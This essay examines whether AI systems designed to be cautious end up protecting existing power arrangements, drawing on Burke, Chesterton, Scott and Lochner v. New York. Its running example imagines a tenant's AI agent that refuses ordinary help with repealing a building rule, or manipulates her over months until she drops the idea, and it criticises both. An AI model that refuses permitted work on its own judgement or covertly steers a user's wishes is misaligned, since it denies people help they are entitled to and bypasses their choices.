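# Cautious AI and the status quo: when AI defaults protect existing social arrangements

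## The arguments for leaving things as they are, and the worry about who benefits

Developers who do not know what people value can build an AI that prefers familiar, approved or reversible actions whenever it is unsure. Such an AI tends to protect the status quo, meaning the laws, customs, holdings and positions of power in force at a stated moment. This makes its design conservative in the literal rather than the party-political sense. Political philosophers have argued since the French Revolution about whether people should keep institutions that they did not design and do not fully understand, and much of that argument also applies to AI. So does the main objection, which is that existing arrangements favour some people over others and that leaving them alone preserves that advantage.

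Suppose a tenant's building allows each flat only ten nights of overnight guests a year, under a rule the owners' board adopted thirty years ago. Her partner works in another city, and she wants to overturn the rule. She asks an AI agent (a program that can send messages and file forms as well as answer questions) to find out how residents can repeal it, write to the neighbours and collect signatures.

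The agent can protect the rule by not acting itself. It drafts the letter but leaves her to send it to the forty households, which never asked for one. It can also decline to help her act, refusing to write the letter or explain the repeal procedure and suggesting only that she keep to ten nights. Or it can shape what she wants, which would leave no refusal in the logs. Over months of conversation, it describes the rule as normal, mentions neighbours who fell out over such things, and offers to book a hotel for each visit, until she drops the idea.

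An agent that won't send the tenant's letter limits its own actions, but one that won't write the letter limits the tenant. A good argument for an agent that holds back may therefore be a poor argument for one that refuses to help. It is harder to judge how an agent shapes the tenant's wishes, because past experience has already shaped them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* notes that John Stuart Mill held that preferences and tastes arise from existing institutions, so even an agent that reads the tenant's wishes correctly may be reading the effect of thirty years under the rule. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes so entrenched that people can hardly revise it.

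### Burke: tested institutions and small stocks of reason

The classic case for leaving things alone is Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke, a member of the British House of Commons who was alarmed by the Revolution, treated government as an experimental science. He argued that nobody can learn it from first principles, and that it takes more experience than one person can gather in a lifetime. In his view, institutions that have lasted draw on that longer experience, because generations have lived under them, found their faults, and corrected them.

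A single reasoner has little to offer against this record. Burke thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and advised people to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages" instead. Society is also too intricate for simple designs, and much of what makes an institution work depends on habits that nobody can put into words, so a reformer cannot easily tell what would be lost. Mistakes are hard to undo, because people can pull down in a season what took centuries to grow, and may lose the knowledge they would need to rebuild it. Burke concluded that anyone who wants to demolish an institution that has served society tolerably well for ages should proceed with "infinite caution", and should not rebuild without tested models to copy.

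Burke did not oppose change as such, and this argument is about its speed and method. He defended the English revolution of 1688 and supported the American one, and he told the French that they could have repaired the walls of their old constitution and built on its foundations. People who make this argument usually cite grand plans that failed, which were products of what James C. Scott called high modernism, the confidence that planners can redesign society from above on scientific lines.

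The case for leaving things as they are can lead to two different instructions for a machine. Procedural conservatism allows change of any size if it comes through accepted procedures or at an accepted pace. Substantive conservatism holds that particular arrangements should stay. A procedurally conservative agent would help the tenant petition for a vote but refuse to forge signatures, while a substantively conservative agent would defend the ten nights.

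James Mill, John Stuart's father, mocked Burke for protecting everything "not because it was good, but, because it existed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this criticism applies only to relativistic conservatism, which accepts whatever system works in a country, whether socialist, feudal or fascist, and improves it a little by its own standards. A non-relativistic conservative can reply that some societies have no living tradition worth conserving. An AI that takes the local status quo as its guide wherever a customer runs it is relativistic in this sense, so Mill's criticism applies to it.

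### Chesterton's fence

The English writer G. K. Chesterton turned the same instinct into a test for a single rule. It appears in *The Thing*, a 1929 collection of essays which, according to the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57*, he originally wrote for Catholic publications. Chesterton imagined a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells the first to go away and think, adding that once the first can come back and explain the fence's use, "I may allow you to destroy it."

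Chesterton's rule requires less than people tend to think. A reformer has to learn how an arrangement arose and what purposes it was meant to serve, but the rule doesn't treat age as a merit or oblige anyone to keep a fence they have understood. Chesterton listed three findings that would count in favour of removal: the purposes were bad, they have since become bad, or the fence no longer serves them. He thought Joan of Arc, who knew why women wore skirts, was the sort of person most justified in not wearing one. Understanding a fence doesn't guarantee permission to remove it, however, because the passage says only that the reformer "may" be allowed to do so.

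In the building example, the tenant's agent might search the board's minutes and find that the owners limited guests because an old boiler could not heat water for more people. The owners replaced the boiler years ago, so the limit can be dropped. Or the minutes might show that the board wanted to keep unmarried couples out, in which case the purpose was bad from the start. Either way, the fence argument requires the agent to investigate why the limit exists, which it can probably do faster than the tenant could, and does not support refusing without investigating.

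Chesterton's rule places the burden of research only on the person who wants to remove the fence, not on the person who likes it. Read strictly, the rule would keep the fence forever if the records of its purpose were lost. Chesterton came close to this position on the family, the institution he was defending in the essay, when he argued that those who could not see its use had better preserve it.

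### Cohen: keeping things for their own sake

Burke and Chesterton both treat an institution's existence as a clue that it is useful. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason for keeping things that does not depend on usefulness. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, Bader (2013) separates three grounds for this bias. The first is that people have personal ties to some things. The second is that a valuable thing deserves regard as the particular thing it is, and not merely for how much value it has. The third is that people should accept some things as given, rather than treat the whole world as material to shape.

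Bader limits the bias with a condition that *x* should be replaced by *y* only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight *x* has because it exists. An example with invented numbers shows how this works and the problem Bader finds with it. If the existing thing is worth 10 and the extra weight is 2, a replacement worth 11 should be rejected, because the gain is only 1, but one worth 12.5 should be accepted. Now suppose someone wrongly adopts the replacement worth 11. Because it now exists, it gets the extra weight too, and since moving from 11 to 12.5 gains only 1.5, the better option must now be rejected. The bias therefore protects anything of value that is already in place, even if it was adopted by mistake.

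Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to the collection reports that Cohen's essay was prompted by a proposal for his college, All Souls, to accept outside funding. Otsuka adds that Cohen took the college's name out of one version for fear that critics would mock him for defending an elite establishment to which he belonged. Still, the bias Cohen defends applies to things that have value, so it covers a cathedral or a college more easily than a limit on overnight guests, which few people cherish for its own sake. Bader complains that Cohen never settled what to do about existing things that are bad.

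### Survival as a sign of power

Chesterton wrote that some person must have thought the fence "would be a good thing for somebody". The main objection is compatible with this reasoning, because what is good for somebody may not be good for everybody. An arrangement can last because it works for most people who live under it, or because the people able to repeal it benefit from it, and an observer cannot tell which from its age alone.

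When Burke wrote his book in 1790, for example, most adults in Britain could not vote, and the minister Richard Price had called the inadequate representation of the people a fundamental grievance. Burke answered that the existing representation was "perfectly adequate to all the purposes" for which anyone could want one. In the same pages he wrote that property is essentially unequal, that great estates need a share of representation out of all proportion to their number, and that the state suffers oppression if hairdressers and candle-makers rule it. Parliament may have served the common purposes of society, but the people who said so were members of it.

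Some scholars have defined conservatism as the justification of inequality and privilege. The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects that definition as too narrow and prefers accounts that locate wisdom in the customs and experience of the whole community. O'Hara (2014), in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind*, cites a scheme by Müller in which a group's programme for keeping its privileges is one dimension of conservatism and a carefully managed process of change is another. British voting reform fits the second description fairly well. Parliament widened the franchise by statute, in stages, from 1832 until women gained the vote on equal terms in 1928, which kept a great many people waiting for most of a century.

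Much of Burke's argument survives the objection. Individuals reasoning alone do know little, and some losses are hard to reverse. But the inference from "it has lasted" to "it works for those under it" is sound only to the extent that the people who bore the burdens could complain, leave or vote. If only owners vote on the building's board, the guest rule's thirty-year survival is weak evidence that it suits tenants.

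### The reversal test

A preference for the status quo may also rest on no evidence. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they cite a survey of electricity customers in California. Researchers asked two groups, one with reliable supply and one with poor supply at lower rates, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's terms. Among those with poor supply, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the reliable service. Bostrom and Ord concede that any single study could have other explanations, and they rely on the larger body of experiments.

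Their reversal test checks for this bias. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall, the test is to consider changing it in the other direction. If that also seems bad, the person should explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. A quantity that can take many values has few local optima, points from which a small step either way makes things worse, so the present value is unlikely to be one.

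A neighbour might object to raising the guest limit from ten nights a year to twenty because it would bring noise and strangers on the stairs, and to lowering it to five because people need to see their families. That neighbour believes a board chose the right number thirty years ago, and should explain why it is right. The explanation has to be something like the hot water running out beyond ten nights, rather than the fact that the limit has always been ten.

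In the double reversal test, Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that will cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the harm. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to clear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. If it seems absurd to poison the water again to keep intelligence at its old level, there is a strong initial case for thinking that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

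The same test can be applied to the building's limit on guest nights. During a water shortage, the city orders that every guest night count double, which effectively cuts the allowance from ten nights to five. The board raises the limit to twenty so that residents keep their ten real nights. When the shortage ends and the order lapses, residents will have twenty real nights unless the board lowers the limit. If the board would vote to return to ten, the old limit has passed a fair test, but if it sees no reason to do so, it already had a reason to raise the limit before the shortage.

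Defenders of the status quo have several replies, and Bostrom and Ord go through them:

- **Transition costs.** The United States might do better with metric units and still be right not to switch, because the switch itself costs so much. Bostrom and Ord answer that people overstate such costs, which they pay once, while the gains continue. The double reversal test also takes them into account, since anyone who declines to undo a change has already weighed them.
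- **Evolved adaptation.** The ratio of heart size to body size is probably near its best value, because selection would have removed worse ones. This holds only if the environment has stayed the same, the trade-offs have too, selection had time to find the best value, and what it selected for was human well-being.
- **Risk.** Where possible losses far exceed possible gains, staying put is prudent. Uncertainty alone does not show this, since results can also turn out better than anyone expected.

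The reply from adaptation is a biological version of Burke's argument, and its last condition raises the worry about power. Genes spread by reproducing, whether or not they make anyone happy. Similarly, an institution may last because it is useful, or because a board made up only of owners keeps it in force.

Cohen's essay suggests another reply. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues that preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, partly because a bias towards existing valuable things may be rational. If so, a person can fail the reversal test without making an error.

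The test is limited to quantities that vary by degrees, such as guest nights or tax rates, and it covers consequences but not rights. Whether tenants may vote on the board at all is a yes-or-no question of standing, which can't be settled by considering a higher or lower number. But Bostrom and Ord do extend the test to distribution, arguing that anyone who opposes both more and less redistribution should explain why the present amount is best. An AI that treats the existing distribution as the neutral choice should give the same explanation.

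### Why developers want caution

Developers do not know exactly what people value, so they may give a machine a mistaken goal. A very capable machine will do more damage if it pursues that goal boldly than if it pursues it timidly. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) builds a proposal on this point. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly destroy humanity. Schwitzgebel thinks the danger is significant but less certain, partly because designers might make such a system humble, cautious and multilateral.

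A humble system would see a real chance that those who disagree with it are right, just as a philosophy professor can think a student may be right about Kant despite knowing far less about him. A cautious system would often not do what it thinks best if that would be disruptive. Instead, it would take a small step, wait to see how others react, and then reassess. A multilateral system would seek support from people, and from AI systems with other goals, before it acted, and it would not manipulate them to get that support.

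The case for caution is based on a problem with standard theories of decision, which in effect let every agent decide for the whole world. Suppose any one agent can bring about outcome A. Even if 99% of agents think outcome B is better, a single dissenter can still impose A. The more agents there are who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge which outcome is better and act on that judgment.

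Schwitzgebel names Burke as a precedent and strengthens his argument by extending to superintelligence the point that each person's stock of reason is small. In a world with several superintelligent systems, each would have to predict the others, and the only way to do that may be to run through all of the other system's reasoning. If so, even a superintelligence could not foresee the results of its interventions.

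This is a strong argument for a machine that holds back from acting on its own, but it applies poorly to one that refuses to help. The tenant is one of the people a multilateral system should consult, not someone with the power to remake the world. An agent that refuses her on its own judgement has decided the matter alone. A rule to "seek approval first" must also specify whose approval counts, and if it includes every owner, each owner has a veto. A rule to "minimise disruption" needs a baseline against which to measure change. Long before programmers faced this choice, it divided American lawyers over *Lochner v. New York*.

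Schwitzgebel says that designers could probably build such a system, but gives no method. He adds ancient Daoism as a second precedent and imagines a superintelligence that regards humans much as a nature lover regards wild animals, letting life take its course even when that is painful. A commenter, Jared Harris, objected that this attitude could lead to preserving people as they are against their wishes, or to steering them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

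### Defaults at scale

A default is what a system does when nobody has told it otherwise. Timid defaults existed before AI. A solicitor who dislikes a case can turn a tenant away, but the tenant can try another solicitor, who may think differently. Suppose instead that a billion people use one company's assistant every week. If one in a thousand of them asked for help changing a rule in a given week, the company's default would affect a million requests. Errors that once varied from office to office would then all go in the same direction.

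Caution has larger effects in agents than in chatbots, because agents do work as well as give advice. An agent that refuses to help the tenant leaves her without the letters, forms and signatures she needs, whereas a chatbot's refusal would deprive her only of an opinion. Meanwhile, the owners' agent keeps counting guest nights and sending out fines, because enforcing an existing rule is familiar, approved work that caution seldom stops. The same default therefore slows the tenant more than the owners, even when both sides' agents have it.

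Burkeans also have reason to worry about cautious AI. Old institutions contain tested knowledge because people who were frustrated with them proposed changes and sometimes succeeded. If AI talks most of those people out of trying, institutions will keep ageing but will be tested less.

Whether a cautious AI protects hard-won knowledge or somebody's advantage depends mostly on whose status quo it is, who chose it, and how people can revise it. The building may have two status quos, the rule as the board wrote it and the habit of neighbours who have ignored it for years, and an agent that protects "how things are" has to pick one. Owners chose the guest rule and a company chose the default that now protects it, perhaps without either asking a tenant. If the board meets every spring and tenants can vote, an agent that sends the tenant to the meeting delays her by a few months, but if tenants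 have no vote and no way to get one, the same advice leaves the rule in place permanently.

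## Planned forests, villages and cities: what failed redesigns teach

Burke argued from one revolution that had barely begun, while James C. Scott could look back on two centuries of grand plans. Scott was an American political scientist who spent much of his career studying peasants in Southeast Asia. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) examines why governments so often harmed the people they meant to help, and it is the strongest historical argument for deferring to existing practice. The blogger Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, called it the book Chesterton would have written had he gone into economic history. But Scott leaned towards anarchism and had no attachment to kings or landlords, so it is hard to dismiss his evidence as a defence of privilege.

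### The German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests, so they needed to know how much timber each one held. Villagers used the same forests for fodder, fruit, kindling, animal bedding, medicines and resin. These uses brought in little revenue, and the officials left them out of their accounts.

Scott describes how one forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, counted the trees in a forest. Beckmann's assistants walked through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with a nail of the right colour. Because they had started with a known number of nails, they could subtract the leftovers to find how many trees of each size the forest contained. They then multiplied each count by the amount of wood in a standard tree of that size, listed in a table, and added the results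 to get the total.

Foresters then planted forests to match the table. They felled the old mixed woods, cleared the undergrowth and planted rows of same-age trees from a few species, mainly Norway spruce. Unskilled crews could work such a forest, and its owner could forecast the yield. The first crop grew very well, but it took about eighty years to mature, so few of the people who planted it lived to see what followed.

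The second crop of spruce grew less well than the first. The German forester Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first planting had grown in soil that the old forest had built up from leaf litter, dead wood, fungi and insects, and spruce alone did not rebuild it. Storms and pests also did more damage to trees of a single species and age. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what earlier foresters had cleared away.

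Plochmann's figure compares later spruce crops with the first one, not with the old mixed forest, so even the poorer crops may have yielded more saleable timber than the woods they replaced. The figure also leaves out the villagers' losses, which began with the first felling, while the plan failed the treasury only gradually and in part.

### Tanzania and Brasília

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted the country's scattered farmers to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water and people could farm partly in common. At first he insisted that the move be voluntary, and most farmers stayed where they were. In late 1973 the government made it compulsory, and over the next three years it resettled at least five million people. Soldiers and party militia took families away in lorries, and in some places they burned houses so that nobody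 would go back.

Planners set the new houses in lines along roads, which made them easy to inspect. The farmers had chosen their old sites for soil and water. Many grew several crops in the same field and worked plots on different kinds of land, so that one failed plot would not ruin the year. By Scott's account, about 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unfit for permanent cultivation, and people had to walk long distances to usable plots. Harvests fell, and the country imported large amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere said that the 1.2 billion shillings spent on those imports would have bought a cow for every Tanzanian family.

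Resettlement explains only part of the shortfall. In the same years, drought struck and oil prices rose about fourfold, and scholars have disagreed about how much each cause contributed. But the farmers' old methods were largely ways of coping with drought, and the government took those methods away just as the rains failed.

Brasília, which Brazil opened as its capital in 1960, failed less severely. Lúcio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer designed it for a thinly settled plateau, with separate zones for work and housing and hardly any ordinary streets. Residents complained that they had no corners to meet on. The plan included no permanent place for the labourers who built the city, so they built their own settlements. By 1980, three quarters of the population lived in places the designers had not foreseen, and the planned city held fewer than half of the 557,000 people projected for it.

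### Legibility and metis

Scott calls a population or a landscape legible when officials at a distance can understand it from records. Surnames, standard measures, land registers and street grids make a society more legible, but they all leave things out. Officials have little choice but to simplify, since nobody can govern millions of people while keeping every local custom in mind. The danger grows when they change the world to fit the record, as the foresters did when they planted the standard tree from their tables.

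Much of what the records omit is metis, a Greek word that Scott uses for practical local knowledge. He defines it as knowledge that comes "only by long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks" (quoted in Farrell 2024, *High Modernism made our world*). He contrasts it with techne, knowledge that people can state fully as rules.

Scott gives an example of knowledge that a survey would have missed, from the Malaysian village where he did fieldwork. Red ants had infested a mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, knew that their enemy was a small black ant whose queens laid eggs in the curled dry leaves of the nipah palm. He set out palm fronds until they were full of eggs, then leaned them against the mango tree as the eggs began to hatch. The black ants drove the red ones out.

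This resembles Burke's argument about tested knowledge, but Burke found that knowledge in the crown, the church and inherited property, while Scott found it among people who farm, herd and repair things, and who keep adjusting their methods. A tenant farmer's knowledge of the soil is a good reason to let the farmer decide what to plant, but not a reason to let a landlord keep half the crop. Scott's evidence is therefore a much better argument for protecting working practices than for protecting property or positions of power, though the term "status quo" covers all three.

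### Four conditions for disaster

Scott did not think legibility causes disasters by itself, since public health and social insurance also depend on it. His example is a map that the Amsterdam statistics office drew in 1941, during the German occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. The occupiers used such records to deport Jews, but a different government could have used the same map to feed them.

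Scott argues that planning turns catastrophic when four conditions occur together. Officials have simplified society into categories they can administer. They share the high modernist's confidence that society can be redesigned from above. The state is authoritarian, and is willing and able to carry out the design by force. Civil society, meaning the associations, newspapers, churches, unions and parties outside the state, is too weak to resist.

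The first two conditions were common in the twentieth century. Planners in Western democracies had censuses and confidence, and they cleared neighbourhoods that residents wanted to keep, but courts, elections and private owners limited what they could do. Tanzania was an intermediate case. Its government could move five million people but could not watch them all afterwards, and many slipped away or did as little as they could on the communal fields. In the Soviet Union, a far stronger state forced farms to collectivise, which led to a famine that killed millions. The comparison is loose because these countries differed in many other ways, but it suggests that the amount of unchecked power mattered a great deal.

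*High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) also reads Scott as an opponent of authoritarian rule, not of science or modernity. If all four conditions are necessary for disaster, a society can avoid it by removing any one of them. It could give up large reforms altogether, as a strict defender of the status quo would advise. Or it could attempt them only where the people affected can object and be heard, which would allow more good reforms to go ahead.

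### From forest tables to training data

An AI that learns about society from data can repeat the foresters' mistake. Developers train it to score well on whatever someone chose to record, and as people act on its recommendations, the world changes to fit those measures. The damage falls mostly on things nobody measured, so the scores stay good, just as the foresters' figures looked excellent for most of a century.

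Suppose the owners' board in the tenant's building asks an AI agent to reduce crowding. The agent has a log of guest nights, and one flat stands out with two hundred. The guest is a carer who sleeps on a chair, but the log doesn't record that. An agent that sends this flat a warning would be acting on accurate data without understanding how people live in the building.

Several writers have applied Scott's argument to computing. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, argue that computers simplify in the ways Scott described, only faster and almost everywhere. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, think the parallel needs more care, because machine learning discards much less information than a nineteenth-century bureaucracy did. Netflix, for instance, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups, and each viewer's choices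 can move them to another group. With data that detailed, the building's agent might well have noticed the carer.

Farrell and Fourcade worry more that people can no longer see how they have been sorted. People who know which category officials have put them in can accept it, dispute it or organise against it, and the officials may then revise it. Until the 1970s, for example, lenders in the United States openly used sex, race and marital status. They also refused loans across whole districts that were poor and mostly Black, a practice known as redlining that anyone could see on a map. After lawmakers banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, and later to signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial disparities persisted but became harder to see. When a formula turns people down one at a time, they may never discover that they share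 a grievance.

This bears on Scott's condition about civil society. A government that wants a passive population usually has to ban newspapers or arrest organisers, but opaque scoring can weaken resistance without any repression, because people don't know whom to join. In *High-Tech Modernism*, a reply to the essay, Janeway (2023) asked for more attention to the limits of machine learning and noted that the concept seems to describe advanced, quasi-liberal economies. Where the police already break up meetings, hidden categories may make less difference.

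Categories can also favour the people who draw them up. Farrell and Fourcade mention American grain buyers who devised grades that benefited them at the farmers' expense. They make a similar point about online platforms, where the company decides what its algorithm should maximise and then presents the results as what users wanted. A cautious AI that consults such data to learn what people prefer may instead be learning what the company chose.

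Language models fit Scott's scheme less neatly. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues, 2025) compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) develop the comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, describing a language model as a "coarse-graining" of a huge body of text, meaning a summary that keeps the main patterns and drops most of the detail. Developers train for good average performance, which makes models worse in rare situations. This disadvantages small groups, people who appear little in the training text, and anything new. Users may also see no sign that the model is handling such a case, although some researchers are working on ways to measure its uncertainty.

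The lack of warning is a serious problem for cautious AI, because a rule to hold back when uncertain what people value works only if the system detects its own uncertainty. The model is likely to be most reliable about widely shared habits and least reliable about the people those habits fit badly. It could therefore endorse a harmful custom with full confidence, and the rule would not apply.

### Could a model take in local knowledge?

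The officials Scott describes simplified partly because they could not read millions of different answers. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) starts from this constraint and suggests that language models could lift it by making people's own accounts of what matters to them usable at scale. A model could read five million statements about soil, water and grazing, which a Tanzanian planner could not have done in 1973, and report that farmers in one district said the new site had no water in August.

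Farrell leaves open whether this would work. A language model is neither techne, which is a set of rules, nor metis, which is learned by long practice in one place. But it may have picked up a great deal of practical knowledge that people wrote down. Mat Isa's trick with the palm fronds is now part of that written record because an American professor happened to live nearby.

Institutions may also fail to use the detail that a model can provide. *Seeing Like a System* (2026), a working paper on intelligent robotics, argues that organisations want systems they can audit, predict and run at scale, and that these demands favour simplified models even when more sensitive ones exist. The same pressure applies to a cautious AI, because an overseer can easily check whether it followed a short list of approved actions but would struggle to check whether it understood how a village works.

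Horning takes a harsher view in *The slovenly wilderness*, drawing on Scott's remark that the destruction of metis, or situated knowledge, is more than an accidental by-product of economic progress. Horning thinks AI makers want customers to believe that their systems can replace this knowledge and take power away from the people who have it. A sceptic could answer that firms sell whatever saves labour. Whatever their motive, the effect on the worker may be much the same, since an employer who no longer needs what a worker knows has less reason to listen to them.

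Even a full record of what people want does not oblige anyone to act on it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined 22 documents, some official and some written by communities, from three cases of public participation in AI governance. It describes a "legibility trap" in which agencies, which have to document their work to account for it, turn what the public tells them into entries in a file and can then treat those entries as a substitute for changing the decision. Three cases cannot establish how common this is, but the trap would remain even if a language model wrote the entries perfectly. The Tanzanian farmers had already made their preference plain by staying put, but they had no way to make the government respect it.

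### Plans that worked

Scott's subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, refers only to "certain" schemes. He chose failures in order to explain them, so his book cannot be used to estimate how often large plans fail. A historian who wanted to estimate that would have to collect the successes too, and count the harm that continued under old arrangements where nobody intervened. Books about failed schemes leave out that harm, such as the deaths of children from smallpox before vaccination.

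The campaign against smallpox was extremely ambitious. When the World Health Organization stepped it up in 1967, the disease was infecting more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Health workers overrode local practice where they had to, as in parts of Afghanistan and Ethiopia, where traditional practitioners inoculated people with live smallpox, which protected many of them but could start new outbreaks. In South Asia, some teams vaccinated people by force. The campaign also relied on local knowledge. Workers went from place to place showing people a picture of an infected child and asking where they had seen the disease, then vaccinated everyone around each case.

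London's sewers also succeeded, even though many of their planners wrongly believed that foul air caused cholera. The new system carried sewage away from the drinking water, and the city's last big outbreak, in 1866, struck a part of the East End that the system did not yet fully serve.

The economist Paul Seabright wrote a sceptical review of Scott's book. In a comment on the LessWrong post *The Aestheticising Vice by Paul Seabright*, a reader objected that ignoring modern methods would mean giving up today's higher crop yields, and that metis and techne work best together. Farrell, who admires Scott, thinks he never offered an alternative as compelling as his criticism. Farrell writes that hardly anyone wants to go back to a society run on peasant knowledge, and that most peasants don't either. He quotes the economist Suresh Naidu, who thinks people cannot take Scott too seriously if they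 want a complex, technologically advanced society, and who mentions building a better high modernism as an option.

Land reform in Japan after the Second World War is a harder case for Scott, because some of his conditions for disaster were present. An occupying army backed the plan, and the landlords were too weak to stop it. Between 1946 and 1950 the government bought up land and sold it to the people who farmed it, and the rented share of farmland fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Local committees of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers carried out the transfers. Unlike the Tanzanian villagers, the farmers who bought land stayed on fields they already knew how to work.

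Sometimes local practice itself needs to change. Scott himself warned against romanticising customary land rights, which tend to favour men, senior families and people of high standing. In Mississippi in the early 1960s, county registrars decided whether an applicant had interpreted a passage of the state constitution well enough to vote, and they used their close knowledge of their counties to keep Black citizens off the rolls. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 overrode them with a crude federal formula. It suspended such tests wherever a state or county had used one and fewer than half of its voting-age residents had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. Within three years, registration among Black adults in Mississippi rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent.

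### Who could refuse

Two of Scott's four conditions concern concentrated power, and the successes suggest that these two matter most. The Japanese tenants had seats on the committees. Black citizens in Mississippi had campaigned for the vote for years, at great risk, and federal law gave them a means to resist their own officials. In Tanzania the government simplified, planned and used force, and the people it moved by lorry had no say. Scott's history is a better argument for protecting people's ability to resist than for protecting whoever is already in charge, because in his worst cases the people in charge were the planners.

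The usual way to make an AI cautious is to have it prefer familiar, approved or reversible actions, but these preferences can conflict. For an AI agent in a Tanzanian district office in 1973, the familiar course would have been to leave the farmers where they were, but the president had ordered them moved, so the approved course would have been to draw up the lorry schedule. Burning their houses would have been approved but hard to reverse. The usual approach doesn't rank the three preferences, and an agent that gave most weight to approval would have helped carry out one of the failures that people cite in favour of caution.

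Protecting resistance cannot mean giving every objector a veto, because that would have given one to the Mississippi registrars. The registrars held office, controlled the rolls, and could vote, sue and lobby Congress, while the farmers could mostly just leave. An agent that took Scott's conditions seriously would ask whether the people burdened by a plan could effectively refuse it. If they could not, the agent would decline to schedule the lorries but would help a farmer write to a newspaper about them, even though the office would consider the letter more disruptive. The agent would also need sources other than the office's files to find out who can refuse, since those files would probably list every family as having agreed to move.

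## Lochner v. New York: how a court's neutral baseline took a side

The officials who moved Tanzania's farmers knew that they were changing society. In other disputes, people disagree about whether a policy changes anything or only corrects an earlier change. The answer depends on the baseline, the state of affairs they compare the policy with. American lawyers have argued about baselines for more than a century, largely because of Lochner v. New York, a case about a baker.

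### Ten hours a day

Joseph Lochner owned a small bakery in Utica, New York. State law limited bakery employees to ten hours a day and sixty a week. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York*, the authorities arrested Lochner in April 1901 because one of his employees, Aman Schmitter, had worked more than sixty hours in a week. It was his second offence, and the court fined him $50, with up to fifty days in jail if he didn't pay.

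Lochner appealed, and in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Writing for the majority, Justice Rufus Peckham relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking away liberty without due process of law. He read "liberty" to include the freedom to buy and sell labour. A state could restrict that freedom under its police power, its general authority to protect health, safety, morals and welfare, but it needed a good reason.

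Peckham found no adequate reason to limit bakers' hours. He wrote that bakers were as intelligent as other workers and could look after themselves. He argued that if a slight health risk justified the limit, legislatures could also restrict the hours of bank clerks who worked in rooms without sunlight. He called such laws "mere meddlesome interferences" with the rights of the individual.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, joined by two colleagues. He quoted one writer on the heat and night work in bakeries, and another who said that bakers seldom lived past fifty and that flour dust inflamed their lungs. Harlan thought the law should stand even if this evidence didn't settle the matter, because reasonable people could disagree and a court should strike down a statute only when it plainly violates the Constitution.

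Reasonable judges disagreed about the law at every stage of appeal. Two of the five judges on New York's first appeal court voted against it, as did three of the seven on the state's highest court and five of the nine on the U.S. Supreme Court. Of the 21 appeal judges who heard the case, 11 voted to uphold the limit on bakers' hours and 10 to strike it down.

With opinion so evenly split, a great deal depended on what a judge presumed should stand. Peckham began with the private bargain and required New York to justify interfering with it, while Harlan began with the statute and required Lochner to justify overturning it. Both thought a judge in doubt should leave something alone, but they reached opposite results. A cautious AI would face the same choice, and it could not use caution to decide whether to protect the bargain or the statute.

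Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting separately, thought the majority had decided the case on an economic theory that much of the country rejected. He wrote that a constitution is for people of fundamentally different views, and that "the accident of our finding certain opinions natural and familiar" should not determine whether a law is valid. Developers who tell an AI to prefer familiar actions rely on a similar accident, since what is familiar to the system depends on its training data.

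### The state behind the bargain

For decades, critics mostly accused the *Lochner* majority of overriding an elected legislature. In his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the justices' error was instead to treat the common law as part of nature. Judges had made the common law's rules of property and contract case by case, just as legislators had made the bakery law. But the justices took those rules for granted, so hours agreed under them looked like the product of free choice. Leaving those hours alone therefore seemed neutral, while changing them seemed to favour workers over employers.

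Sunstein later called this way of thinking "status quo neutrality". In a reply quoted in a Claremont Review of Books essay, he argued that government rules "constitute" the distribution of wealth. If so, a government that leaves the market alone is still enforcing one set of rules instead of another.

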